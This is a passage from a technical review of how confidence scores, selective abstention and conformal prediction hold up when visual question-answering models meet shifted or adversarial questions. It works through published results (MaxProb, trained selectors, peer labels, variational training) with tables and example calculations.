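| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on the original test images and under mild distortion, but its calibration error grew considerably as the distortion increased. On the advertising data, it raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on familiar data does not usually mean better calibration under shift.

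The same table contains the best evidence against treating this failure as inevitable. On ImageNet, the ensemble's calibration error was only 0.053 at the upper quartile, a third of the figure for unadjusted probabilities. Networks with twice as many filters showed no such gain, so the benefit did not come from size alone. However, ensembles need more computation, and their calibration also deteriorated on shifted data. The classifiers are also old, and some later families are better calibrated, so the numbers may not apply to current multimodal models. Those models still need to be tested on shifted data, because a low calibration error on familiar data does not guarantee a low error after a shift.

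Kamath and colleagues found the same problem in question answering a year later. Their model's MaxProb was lower on average for the unfamiliar datasets, as it should be, but not low enough. Among answers with a MaxProb of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it came from another dataset. The model was underconfident on SQuAD because SQuAD's test data list several accepted answers where its training data list only one. When the researchers allowed only one answer in the test as well, the model was well calibrated on SQuAD but still overconfident on the other datasets.

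No rescaling of MaxProb can correct this, because it would have to turn 0.6 into 0.8 for one question and 0.45 for another. If answers scored 0.6 were equally common in both sources, 62.5% of them would be right overall, so a tester who looked only at the pooled questions would find almost perfect calibration at that score.

### Accuracy and ranking can fail separately

Overconfidence does not in itself prevent a score from ranking answers well. Equally, a good ranking does not keep risk down when accuracy falls. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy, and suppose that a share $u$ of its right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong answers pass the threshold. Then

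$$\text{coverage} = Au + (1-A)w, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{(1-A)w}{Au + (1-A)w}.$$

AUROC does not depend on how many of the answers are right, but coverage and risk do.

A fall in C@R does not prove that a score has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because C@R also depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a score has only two values, high and low, and 60% of right answers and 2% of wrong answers get the high value. Its AUROC is 0.79 whatever the accuracy. If the model is right on 80% of familiar questions, a system that gives only the high-scoring answers has 48.4% coverage and 0.8% risk. If accuracy falls to 40% on shifted questions and nothing else changes, coverage falls to 25.2% and risk rises to 4.8%. C@1% drops from 48.4% to zero because there is no stricter threshold to try. A finer score would preserve some coverage.

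When a system receives questions from several sources, its confidence scores can rank answers perfectly within each source but less well across the pooled data. Suppose that right answers to familiar questions have a confidence of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.5, while right answers to shifted questions have 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8. Within each source, the AUROC is 1. In the pooled data, wrong answers to shifted questions rank above right answers to familiar ones, and if all four groups are equally large, the AUROC falls to 0.75.

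Kamath and colleagues observed a milder form of this effect. They compared MaxProb with a selector that predicts errors from passage length, answer length and the five highest probabilities. The two performed about equally well when all test questions came from one source, but the selector was clearly better when the questions came from a mix of sources.

In their main experiment, each test set had 4,000 questions from SQuAD and 4,000 from an unfamiliar dataset. The selector had trained on 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from another unfamiliar dataset, so it had never seen the one in the test. These are averages over the 20 possible pairs of unfamiliar datasets:

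| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Selector trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Selector trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect score | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Coverage falls on the mixture for two reasons, lower accuracy and imperfect ranking of answers by confidence. On SQuAD alone, the model could answer every question and still be about 81% accurate. On the mixture, even a confidence score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would reach only 74.9% coverage at 80% accuracy, so lower accuracy alone reduces coverage by 25 points. MaxProb loses another 27 points because it ranks some wrong answers above right ones. Part of this second loss is not due to the shift, since MaxProb's ranking is imperfect on SQuAD too. This does not lower coverage there at 80% accuracy,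 because the model meets that target even when it answers every question.

### A threshold carried over to a mixture

An operator chooses a threshold before knowing what users will ask, and then applies it to familiar and shifted questions alike. Let $\alpha$ be the share of shifted questions. At the chosen threshold, the system has coverage $c_1$ and risk $r_1$ on familiar questions, and $c_2$ and $r_2$ on shifted ones. Out of all questions, it answers a share $(1-\alpha)c_1$ that are familiar and $\alpha c_2$ that are shifted. Multiplying each share by its risk gives the errors, so the overall risk is

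$$r = \frac{(1-\alpha)c_1r_1 + \alpha c_2r_2}{(1-\alpha)c_1 + \alpha c_2}.$$

Suppose the system answers 40% of familiar questions with a risk of 0.5%, below a limit of 1%. One question in ten is shifted. The system answers only 20% of the shifted questions, but 30% of those answers are wrong. Among 10,000 questions, it gives 3,600 answers to familiar questions, with 18 errors, and 200 answers to shifted ones, with 60 errors. Shifted questions account for about 5% of the answers but 77% of the errors, and the overall risk is 78/3,800, or about 2.05%, which is four times the risk on familiar questions.

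Coverage fell by half in this example, so the score did respond to the shift, but not enough. Staying within 1% would require a risk of at most 10% on the shifted answers. If that risk remained at 30%, the system could answer no more than about 6% of the shifted questions.

C@R does not show this failure, because its threshold comes from the test set. On the mixture, that threshold would be high enough to bring the risk down to 1%, and C@R would be the remaining coverage. The model and score could achieve this coverage, but choosing the right threshold would require knowing the test answers in advance.

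Effective reliability measures how well a threshold fixed in advance performs. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, the system in the example scores 0.198 on familiar questions alone. On the mixture it gives 3,722 right and 78 wrong answers per 10,000 questions, for a score of (3,722 − 7,800)/10,000, or about −0.41, which is worse than the 0 it would score by declining every question. Lower accuracy and a weaker ranking also reduce the score. To isolate the threshold's share of the loss, a tester can also compute the score with the best threshold for the mixture and take the difference.

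Dancette and colleagues also found the effect in practice. Using VQAv2 questions, they set a threshold on OFA-Large's MaxProb that aimed at 1% risk. The risk was 1.01% on other VQAv2 questions, but 1.57% when a tenth of the questions came from AdVQA.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one. It comes with a mathematical guarantee that the set contains the right answer with a probability the developer chooses in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Kostumov, Nutfullin and colleagues, 2024) applied it to more than 20 multimodal models on multiple-choice questions about images. Each question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above".

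The developer first takes $n$ calibration questions with known answers and computes a score for each. In the simplest version this is $s = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right option. For a permitted miss rate $\delta$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

For a new question, the set contains every option whose $1-p$ is at most $\hat q$. With 99 calibration questions and a miss rate of 10%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If a question's six options have probabilities of 0.62, 0.22, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, the set contains the first two. Large sets indicate doubt, so a system could answer only when the set contains one option.

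The guarantee depends on exchangeability, as does the risk bound in *Look Again Before You Abstain*. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines data as exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. When the new question's score is ranked together with the calibration scores, it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It falls within the first 90 with a probability of 90%, and whenever it does, the prediction set contains the right answer. The guarantee does not depend on any property of the model, so it holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or was trained on quite different data.

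The literature calls the share of sets that contain the right answer "coverage", but that word has a different meaning in selective prediction, so "set coverage" is clearer. Set coverage is an average over all questions and does not limit the risk among single-answer sets. If 40 of 100 questions get single-answer sets and eight of those are wrong, the risk among them is 20%. Set coverage is still 90% if only two of the 60 larger sets miss the right answer.

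Shift removes the guarantee, but it doesn't determine how much the coverage of the prediction sets will fall. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured coverage under shift for CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with written labels. They set thresholds for 90% coverage on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, then applied the same thresholds to other image collections. For renditions and filtered photographs, they used only the 200 ImageNet classes that these collections contain. Their score, adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds up the probabilities of all labels at least as probable as the right one.

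| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Sketches | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Artistic and other renditions | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Adversarially filtered photographs | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

Under several shifts the loss of coverage is small, which is the strongest argument for using the method without a valid guarantee. But the result depends on the score. With the simpler score $1-p$, set coverage on the adversarially filtered photographs was only 29% to 45%. Coverage also varies widely between classes, which the averages don't show. For sketches, 10–12% of the classes had set coverage below 70%, and the worst had 0%. With 50 sketches per class, chance alone would put almost no class below 70%.

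Another of Sharma and Dutta's findings matters more for detecting errors. The set contained the right label 97–99% of the time when the model's top label for a sketch was right, but only 65–75% of the time when the top label was wrong, which is when a user most needs the set. Nothing the researchers measured on the original photographs, including accuracy and confidence by class, helped much in predicting which classes would fail.

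These models assign labels rather than answer questions, so their figures cannot be transferred to VQA, but the assumption is the same in both tasks. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) extended conformal prediction to free-form questions about video, which have no list of options. Their method first determines how many answers to sample so that at least one is likely to be acceptable, then filters the samples. If each stage is allowed a 5% miss rate, the total miss rate is at most 9.75%. The proof assumes exchangeable data at both stages.

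The assumption can break even without a change in the images or wording. In medical image classification, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) resampled a familiar test set so that some diagnoses became more common and others rarer, which alone violated the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows that the guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the developer changes the configuration in which the model produces its scores, and it gives an extreme counterexample in which set coverage is zero.

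Most repairs need data from the new source. The medical paper recommends collecting a new calibration set for each domain, which restores exchangeability but requires labelling. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) suggests updating the calibration data periodically, giving less weight to old examples, and adding a detector for questions that are far out-of-distribution. Sharma and Dutta tested a method that realigns the scores using unlabelled images from the new source. It restored average set coverage on sketches to 89–90%, but coverage for the worst class remained at zero.

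*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses a narrower problem, in which familiar groups appear in new proportions. Across 100 simulated test environments, the standard method missed its target in a significant number, while the proposed method met it in most. Developers can prepare for these shifts before deployment, but adversarial questions are harder to prepare for because people choose them after seeing how the system behaves.

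### If most traffic is ordinary

A defender of in-distribution testing can reply that shifted test sets underestimate how well a system works in practice. AdVQA contains only questions that a model answered incorrectly, and no ordinary service receives only such questions, so a system that looks useless on AdVQA may still serve most of its users well.

The result of the mixture formula depends heavily on the share of shifted questions. This table changes only that share and keeps the coverages and risks from the earlier example.

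| Share of shifted questions | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 0.65% |
| 3.3% | 1.00% |
| 10% | 2.05% |
| 50% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 30% |

If one question in a hundred is shifted, the system stays well within its 1% risk limit, and the reply is correct. If one in thirty is shifted, the system reaches the limit. A developer would therefore need evidence that the share of shifted questions is below about 3%, not just an impression that most questions are ordinary. The tolerable share also depends on the safety margin. A threshold set for exactly 1% risk on familiar questions leaves no room for any shifted questions with a higher risk.

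Adversarial questions probably also overstate the risk on shifted questions that were not chosen for their difficulty. Dancette and colleagues found that VizWiz questions were easier for models to distinguish from VQAv2 questions than AdVQA questions were, and coverage was higher as a result. But someone who wants the system to fail can repeat any question that makes it fail, so the share of adversarial questions may not stay small.

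Risk averaged over all traffic is also the wrong standard for some users. If 1% of a service's questions come from blind people and the rest are familiar, the overall risk can be 0.65% even when the risk on answers to blind users is 30%. A test set of only shifted questions can estimate the risk for those users, but not the risk over all traffic. If coverage and risk were reported separately for each source, at one threshold fixed in advance, an operator could calculate the overall risk for any share of shifted questions.

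## Model probabilities and trained selectors on mixed questions

Researchers can test a confidence score under distribution shift by adding adversarial questions to ordinary ones in known proportions. Dancette and colleagues added AdVQA questions to VQAv2 in this way to test two scores, MaxProb and a trained selector. Wieczorek and colleagues later used the same mixtures to test a different way of training the whole model. The selector comes from Whitehead and colleagues, who tested it only on VQAv2.

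### What a selector receives and predicts

A selector uses the model's intermediate computations as well as the probabilities that MaxProb uses. Whitehead and colleagues' selector is a small neural network that predicts the VQA accuracy of the model's answer. Its four inputs are the VQA model's internal representations of the image, of the question and of the two combined, and the probabilities of the possible answers. The VQA model stays frozen while the selector trains.

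The selector's training target matters because VQA grading gives partial credit. A selector trained to classify CLIP-ViL's answers as right or wrong reached a C@1% of 6.51% on the researchers' validation questions, while one trained to predict the accuracy itself reached 12.92%. A right-or-wrong target doesn't distinguish an answer that one worker gave from an answer that all ten gave, and at a strict risk limit the system has to select answers of the second kind.

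The researchers trained the VQA models on VQAv2's training set, then split its validation set into 86,000 questions for training the selector, 22,000 for validating it and 106,000 for testing. This table gives C@1% on the test questions. Vector scaling is a simpler correction that adjusts the raw output for each possible answer before the system computes MaxProb.

| Model | MaxProb | MaxProb after vector scaling | Selector | Perfect score |
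|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 5.84% | 6.22% | 8.30% | 60.27% |
| ViLBERT | 7.49% | 8.81% | 11.26% | 63.00% |
| VisualBERT | 6.85% | 9.72% | 10.67% | 63.96% |
| CLIP-ViL | 6.83% | 12.43% | 15.66% | 65.71% |

The selector more than doubled CLIP-ViL's coverage, although vector scaling alone achieved over half of that gain. The selector helped mostly at strict risk limits. At a limit of 20%, it raised coverage only from 82.30% to 82.74%.

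Whitehead and colleagues gave the selector one input at a time to test whether it could work just by recognising hard questions or poor photographs. C@1% was 0.02% with only the question, zero with only the image, and 13.26% with only the combined representation, slightly more than with all four inputs. The useful information is therefore in how the image and the question fit together.

All these results are in-distribution for both the model and the selector, so they don't show whether the selector had learned to recognise errors in general or only the kinds that models make on VQAv2.

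### Labels from peer models

A selector needs examples of errors, and a model makes too few on questions it has already trained on. That is why Whitehead and colleagues kept 86,000 questions away from the VQA model. The model then has less to learn from, and the selector gets only about a sixth of the available questions. Dancette and colleagues avoid both losses with a method they call Learning from Your Peers:

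1. Divide all the training questions into ten subsets that share no photographs.
2. Train ten "peer" models, each on nine of the subsets.
3. Have each peer answer the questions in the subset that it did not train on, and grade its answers.
4. Train the final VQA model on all ten subsets.
5. Train the selector to predict the peers' grades from the final model's internal representations.

If $D_n$ is the subset that peer $f_n$ did not train on, the label for a question $x_i$ in $D_n$ is

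$$\xi_i = \text{Acc}\big(f_n(x_i)\big).$$

A low label marks a question that a similar model could not answer without training on it, even if the final model has since memorised the answer. Once trained, the system needs only the final model and the selector. Training the peers takes extra compute, but in one test two peers gave almost the same result as ten (a C@1% of 27.64% with two and 27.71% with ten).

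The researchers used CLIP-ViL and two sizes of OFA, a model for several tasks that combine images and text. OFA-Base has 180 million parameters and OFA-Large has 470 million. The training data were VQAv2's training set and the 86,000 questions that had been reserved for the selector, about 530,000 questions in all. The table compares C@1% on the 106,000 VQAv2 test questions.

| Confidence score | CLIP-ViL | OFA-Base | OFA-Large |
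|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb, model trained on all the data | 5.54% | 14.88% | 16.31% |
| Selector trained on held-out questions | 15.79% | 23.78% | 30.86% |
| Selector trained on the model's own grades, all the data | 6.45% | 26.64% | 31.47% |
| Selector trained on the peers' grades, all the data | 18.40% | 27.71% | 32.92% |

Peer labels made the greatest difference for CLIP-ViL, which fits its training data most closely. It scored 87.40% on its training questions but only 70.72% on the test, so its own grades, when used to train the selector, understated how often it fails. OFA-Base had a smaller gap (82.92% against 75.18%), and its own grades were almost as useful as peer labels.

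For OFA-Base, much of the advantage over the held-out selector probably comes from having more data. C@1% was 23.30% with peer labels for a tenth of the questions and 26.03% with peer labels for a quarter. The held-out selector, which had about a sixth of the questions, scored between these two figures.

### When a tenth of the questions are adversarial

For the mixed tests, Dancette and colleagues removed every AdVQA question whose photograph appeared in the training data. They combined the remaining 5,008 questions with 45,000, 10,000, 5,000 or 2,500 VQAv2 test questions, so AdVQA made up about 10%, 33%, 50% or 67% of the mixture. No model or selector in the main experiments was trained on AdVQA.

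The table gives results for OFA-Large, averaged over five runs. The last column is a calculated reference value, the coverage a system would have if it matched the peer-trained selector's 32.92% on VQAv2 questions and declined every AdVQA question.

| Share of AdVQA | Accuracy | C@1%, MaxProb | C@1%, held-out selector | C@1%, peer-trained selector | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8% | 16.31% | 30.86% | 32.92% | 32.9% |
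| 10% | 74.8% | 1.30% | 23.53% | 25.38% | 29.6% |
| 33% | 67.8% | 0.13% | 9.18% | 9.44% | 21.9% |
| 50% | 62.9% | 0.12% | 5.56% | 3.51% | 16.5% |
| 67% | 57.5% | 0.08% | 3.03% | 0.08% | 11.0% |

When one question in ten comes from AdVQA, accuracy falls by three points, but MaxProb loses more than 90% of its coverage. If it had declined every AdVQA question, its coverage would have been 14.7%. But the model gave wrong answers to AdVQA questions such high probabilities that they ranked among its most confident answers. At 1.30% coverage, it answers only about 650 of the 50,008 questions, so six or seven completely wrong answers are enough to reach the limit.

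The same sensitivity makes the exact MaxProb figures unreliable even on in-distribution questions. OFA-Base's C@1% was 3.45% when it trained only on VQAv2's training set and 14.88% when it trained on all the data, although its accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Its C@5% hardly changed, from 45.60% to 46.15%. OFA-Large's C@5% with MaxProb also falls more gradually than its C@1% as AdVQA questions are added, from 53.83% on VQAv2 alone to 43.70% when a tenth of the questions come from AdVQA and 21.01% when a third do.

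The peer-trained selector does much better on the 10% mixture. Its coverage falls by 7.5 points, and the reference value accounts for 3.3 of those points. But its coverage is well below the reference at higher shares, and at 67% it has no advantage over MaxProb at the 1% limit. A coverage of 0.08% is six answers out of about 7,500. At the 5% limit, where a single error matters less, the selector covers 10.28% of the 67% mixture and MaxProb covers 0.54%.

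The selector trained on held-out questions outperforms the peer-trained one once AdVQA makes up half of the mixture. This may be because the peer-trained selector uses the final model's representations of questions that model has trained on, which may differ from its representations of new questions. Held-out questions do not have this problem. As a compromise, Dancette and colleagues trained the VQA model only on VQAv2's training set, and trained the selector on peer labels for that set plus the model's own grades for the held-out questions. This improved effective reliability for OFA-Large at every share of AdVQA, but for OFA-Base it was worse than the peer-trained selector on all four mixtures.

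### Thresholds fixed on ordinary questions

Dancette and colleagues also tested thresholds fixed on VQAv2 validation questions. With OFA-Large and a threshold set for 1% risk, the peer-trained selector answered 32.79% of the VQAv2 test questions at 0.99% risk. When a tenth of the questions came from AdVQA, it answered 30.17% at 1.47% risk. On that mixture, MaxProb had only slightly higher risk but answered less than half as many questions.

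The threshold works much worse on the adversarial questions than these averages suggest. Subtracting VQAv2's expected contribution suggests that the selector accepted about 7% of the AdVQA questions and that roughly a quarter of those answers were wrong. The estimate is rough because the mixture contains only a sample of the VQAv2 test questions. OFA-Large gets about 52% of AdVQA wrong when it answers every question, so the selector cut its error rate there by about half. On VQAv2, the same threshold cut it from 22% to 1%.

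The next table gives the effective reliability, in percent, of peer-trained selectors under a heavy penalty of 100 for each wrong answer. A system that never answers scores zero.

| Share of AdVQA | CLIP-ViL | OFA-Base | OFA-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.74 | 16.30 | 18.78 |
| 10% | 7.12 | 10.88 | 10.34 |
| 33% | 3.40 | −2.81 | −12.91 |
| 50% | −0.04 | −11.27 | −29.46 |
| 67% | −0.89 | −20.65 | −44.52 |

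With MaxProb, OFA-Large scores 6.29 on VQAv2 alone, −2.46 when AdVQA makes up a tenth of the questions, and −56.21 when it makes up 67%. Dancette and colleagues write that all methods fall below zero once AdVQA makes up a third of the questions, but in their results CLIP-ViL with the peer-trained selector still scores 3.40. In a mixture of 15,000 questions, each completely wrong answer lowers the score by 0.67 points, so about five more errors would have brought that score down to zero.

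The ranking of the three models reverses as the share of AdVQA grows. OFA-Large is the best on VQAv2 but the worst once AdVQA makes up a third or more of the questions. The researchers conclude that the better a model is in-distribution, the more it loses when its threshold is transferred to mixed questions. This may be because a better model's threshold lets it answer more questions. At a target of 1% risk, OFA-Large answered 32.79% of VQAv2 questions and CLIP-ViL only 16.78%. OFA-Large is therefore also likely to answer more adversarial questions, and at a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, almost any answer with a substantial chance of being wrong lowers the score.

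The threshold is only part of the explanation. With the best threshold for the 67% mixture, CLIP-ViL's peer-trained selector had a C@1% of 2.13%, against 0.08% for OFA-Large, so OFA-Large was also worse at separating right from wrong answers at the very top of its ranking. This is surprising because CLIP-ViL closely resembles the model that AdVQA's questions were written to fool, and it is less accurate than OFA-Large on AdVQA. With only three models of two designs, the pattern may depend as much on the models' designs as on their accuracy. Still, the results show that a developer who chooses a model by its in-distribution coverage can pick the one that does worst on a mixture.

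### Remedies that did not help

If a selector fails because it does not detect that a question is unusual, an obvious remedy is to add that information to its inputs. Dancette and colleagues did this with the output of two out-of-distribution detectors. The first measures how close a question's representation is to its nearest neighbours in the training data. The second groups the training data into clusters and computes the Mahalanobis distance to them. Both treat the image and the question separately.

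On the mixture with 10% AdVQA, C@1% for an OFA model was 19.05% without these features, 19.92% with the first and 18.99% with the second. Neither feature changed C@5% by more than 0.1 points. Varying the number of neighbours or clusters between 1 and 1,000 made no significant difference.

A detector estimates whether an input resembles the training data, while a selector has to estimate whether the answer is right. AdVQA's photographs come from the same collection as VQAv2's, and questions such as how many people are in a picture are common in both. The AdVQA version may be hard because a person is half hidden behind a car, and a detector that examines the image and the question separately would miss that difficulty.

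Mixtures with VizWiz support this explanation. OFA-Base was less accurate on half VQAv2 and half VizWiz (48.1%) than on half VQAv2 and half AdVQA (59.6%). Yet the peer-trained selector reached a C@1% of 11.81% with VizWiz and only 3.98% with AdVQA. Declining all VizWiz questions would have given about 13.9%, so the selector came close to that figure without training on any photographs by blind people. MaxProb had a C@1% of zero on the VizWiz mixture. The model's representations evidently differed for the unfamiliar photographs in a way that a selector could use, but the model's own probabilities did not fall enough.

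A second remedy is to train the selector on some shifted data in the hope that it generalises to other kinds of shift. Kamath and colleagues found that this works for questions about text. Dancette and colleagues added the training sets of OK-VQA and VizWiz to the held-out VQAv2 questions and tested OFA-Base on the AdVQA mixtures.

| Training data for the selector | C@1%, 10% AdVQA | C@10%, 10% AdVQA | C@1%, 50% AdVQA | C@10%, 50% AdVQA |
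|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 only | 19.00% | 58.97% | 2.68% | 26.72% |
| VQAv2, OK-VQA and VizWiz | 18.48% | 59.40% | 2.56% | 26.82% |
| VQAv2 and OK-VQA | 18.38% | 59.80% | 1.73% | 26.33% |

The researchers describe the effect as a decrease, but the change from 19.00% to 18.48% is too small to support that. These are single runs, and the main experiments report 18.32% instead of 19.00% for what appears to be the same model, selector and mixture. The safer conclusion is that the additional data did not help.

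The contrast with text has several possible causes, which no experiment has separated. Kamath and colleagues measured coverage at 80% and 90% accuracy, where an occasional confident error has little effect. At the comparable limit in the table, C@10%, the extra data produced small gains in three of the four comparisons. The selectors also differ. The text selector used passage length, answer length and a few probabilities, which mean much the same in every dataset. A selector with access to a model's full internal representations can instead learn to recognise VizWiz photographs and assign them low confidence, which does not help on AdVQA. Finally, the questions in the unfamiliar text datasets were not chosen because a model got them wrong.

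Training the VQA model and the selector together gave worse results than training them one after the other. On the 10% mixture, OFA-Base's C@1% was 10.74% with joint training and 19.72% with separate training. The researchers suspect that the selector was hard to train while the VQA model's representations and errors kept changing.

### A distribution over the model's weights

A selector leaves the VQA model unchanged. Wieczorek and colleagues instead change how the model is trained, to make its own probabilities more informative. Ordinary training produces one value for each weight $\theta$ in the network, but their method, Variational VQA, learns a normal distribution with a mean and a variance for each weight. The variance is small if the training data determine the weight closely, and large if many values would work nearly as well.

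The training objective for the distribution $q(\theta)$ has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\bar\ell(\theta)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first part is the average error on the training data for weights drawn from $q$. The second part penalises the difference between $q$ and $p$, the distribution assumed at the start. The factor $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Until recently this kind of training did not work well for large networks. Wieczorek and colleagues use an optimiser called IVON, which needed at most about 4% more training time than AdamW, the standard choice.

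To answer a question, the system draws 64 sets of weights and runs the model once with each. For every possible answer, it computes the mean $\bar\mu$ and the standard deviation $\bar\sigma$ of the 64 probabilities. The answer $\kappa$ with the highest mean is the system's answer, and its confidence is

$$g(x) = \bar\mu_\kappa(x) - \bar\sigma_\kappa(x).$$

Suppose two answers both have a mean probability of 0.90, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.15. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives confidences of 0.88 and 0.75, so the system would withhold the second answer first. If the probabilities follow a normal distribution, this confidence is roughly their 16th percentile, a deliberately pessimistic estimate. The subtraction doesn't change the answers themselves.

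The researchers tested ViLT and two sizes of BEiT-3, all of which choose from the usual fixed list of answers. C@1% on VQAv2, averaged over three runs for the first five rows, separates the contributions of training, sampling and the new score:

| Method | Runs of the model per question | ViLT | BEiT-3 base | BEiT-3 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MaxProb | 1 | 10.58% | 18.55% | 32.15% |
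| Ordinary training, dropout | 64 | 16.63% | 20.11% | 34.52% |
| Variational, mean weights only | 1 | 13.32% | 21.98% | 35.35% |
| Variational, average of the samples | 64 | 19.24% | 23.87% | 36.00% |
| Variational, mean minus deviation | 64 | 19.68% | 24.66% | 37.05% |
| Ordinary training, trained selector | 1 | – | 26.53% | 39.53% |

Accuracy hardly changes across the first five rows, so the gains come from better confidence estimates. For BEiT-3 large, variational training without sampling accounts for 3.2 of the 4.9 points. For ViLT, sampling matters more. Subtracting the standard deviation adds about a point or less in each case.

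An ordinary selector did better than Variational VQA on both models on which the researchers compared them, and it needs only one run of the large model. The comparison slightly favours the selector, because its underlying model was more accurate (79.45% against 78.89% for BEiT-3 large). Variational VQA avoids the separate training phase that a selector needs, and the researchers suggest combining the two. They compared them only on VQAv2, so the results do not show which works better on AdVQA.

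For BEiT-3 large, they give C@1% at each share of AdVQA:

| Share of AdVQA | Ordinary training, MaxProb | Variational VQA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.2% | 37.3% | 5.1 |
| 10% | 25.4% | 30.2% | 4.8 |
| 33% | 11.0% | 15.8% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 4.5 |
| 67% | 2.6% | 6.5% | 3.9 |

Coverage falls by about the same number of points with both methods, so the ratio between them grows. The variational model answers 1.2 times as many questions as the ordinary one on VQAv2, and 2.5 times as many when 67% of the questions come from AdVQA. It kept most of its initial five-point lead but lost more than four fifths of its own coverage, so the larger ratio is not strong enough evidence for Wieczorek and colleagues' view that variational training may be fundamentally more robust.

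The system still answers mostly yes/no questions, which are easy to guess. When AdVQA makes up 67% of the mixture, the system answers 17.5% of yes/no questions, 2.8% of questions with other short answers and none with numeric answers. Yes/no questions are 29% of this mixture but nearly four fifths of the questions answered. Coverage of questions with numeric answers was already only 13.2% on VQAv2, and AdVQA has many more of them. A user who relies on the system for counting would get almost no answers at 1% risk.

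MaxProb's near-total failure at a 10% share of AdVQA was found with OFA and CLIP-ViL, and it does not hold for all models' probabilities. In the baseline column for the same share, BEiT-3 large with plain MaxProb keeps a C@1% of 25.4%, as much as OFA-Large with its peer-trained selector and about twenty times as much as OFA-Large with MaxProb. The two models have similar accuracy but compute probabilities differently. BEiT-3 scores each possible answer directly, while OFA multiplies the probabilities of tokens. Wieczorek and colleagues also stopped training when average coverage at risks from 1% to 5% was highest, because they had noticed that coverage at strict limits starts to fall before accuracy does. Either difference could matter, and nobody has tested them separately.

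### Models that write their answers freely

Every model tested on these mixtures has fewer than a billion parameters and chooses from a fixed list of answers. OFA generates its answers token by token, but its decoder permits only sequences on the list. When the right answer to an AdVQA question is missing from the list, the model must be wrong, and a selector can improve by learning to recognize such questions. Current multimodal models are usually much larger and generate answers without a fixed list, so the effects may differ in size for them.

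*HARMONY* (Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) trains a selector for the multimodal models LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. The selector uses a pretrained network to predict whether an answer is right from the question, the answer's tokens, the probability of each token and the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. It improved AUROC by up to five percent over earlier methods on VizWiz and A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions that need common sense or outside knowledge. In these main experiments, the selector was trained on questions from the same dataset it was tested on, so the gains are on questions that are in-distribution for the selector, even where the photographs are unusual for the model.

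In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict correctness from hidden states, on GQA and tested them on VQAv2 and on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. For each model and dataset they used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. The table gives the median AUROC of seven confidence scores, including the probes, the probability of the answer's tokens, measures of how stable the answer is when the hidden states change slightly, and combinations of these.

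| Model | GQA | VQAv2 | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.797 | 0.724 | 0.779 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.828 | 0.758 | 0.745 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.745 | 0.774 | 0.733 |

The median falls by about 0.07 on VQAv2 for two of the models and rises slightly for the other two, so there is no general collapse. This is encouraging for trained scores, but the shift is mild, because GQA and VQAv2 both consist of short questions about everyday photographs. The medians also do not isolate the performance of the probes, and an AUROC of about 0.76 does not measure how many confident errors are at the top of the ranking. Such errors ruined C@1% for OFA-Large.

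Model size alone does not seem to make correctness easier to predict. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports on probes that read the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3 just before they begin to answer. In one setting, the probe was less accurate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the 3-billion-parameter one. The probes also identified which items belonged to the right solution more accurately than they predicted whether the model would give that solution.

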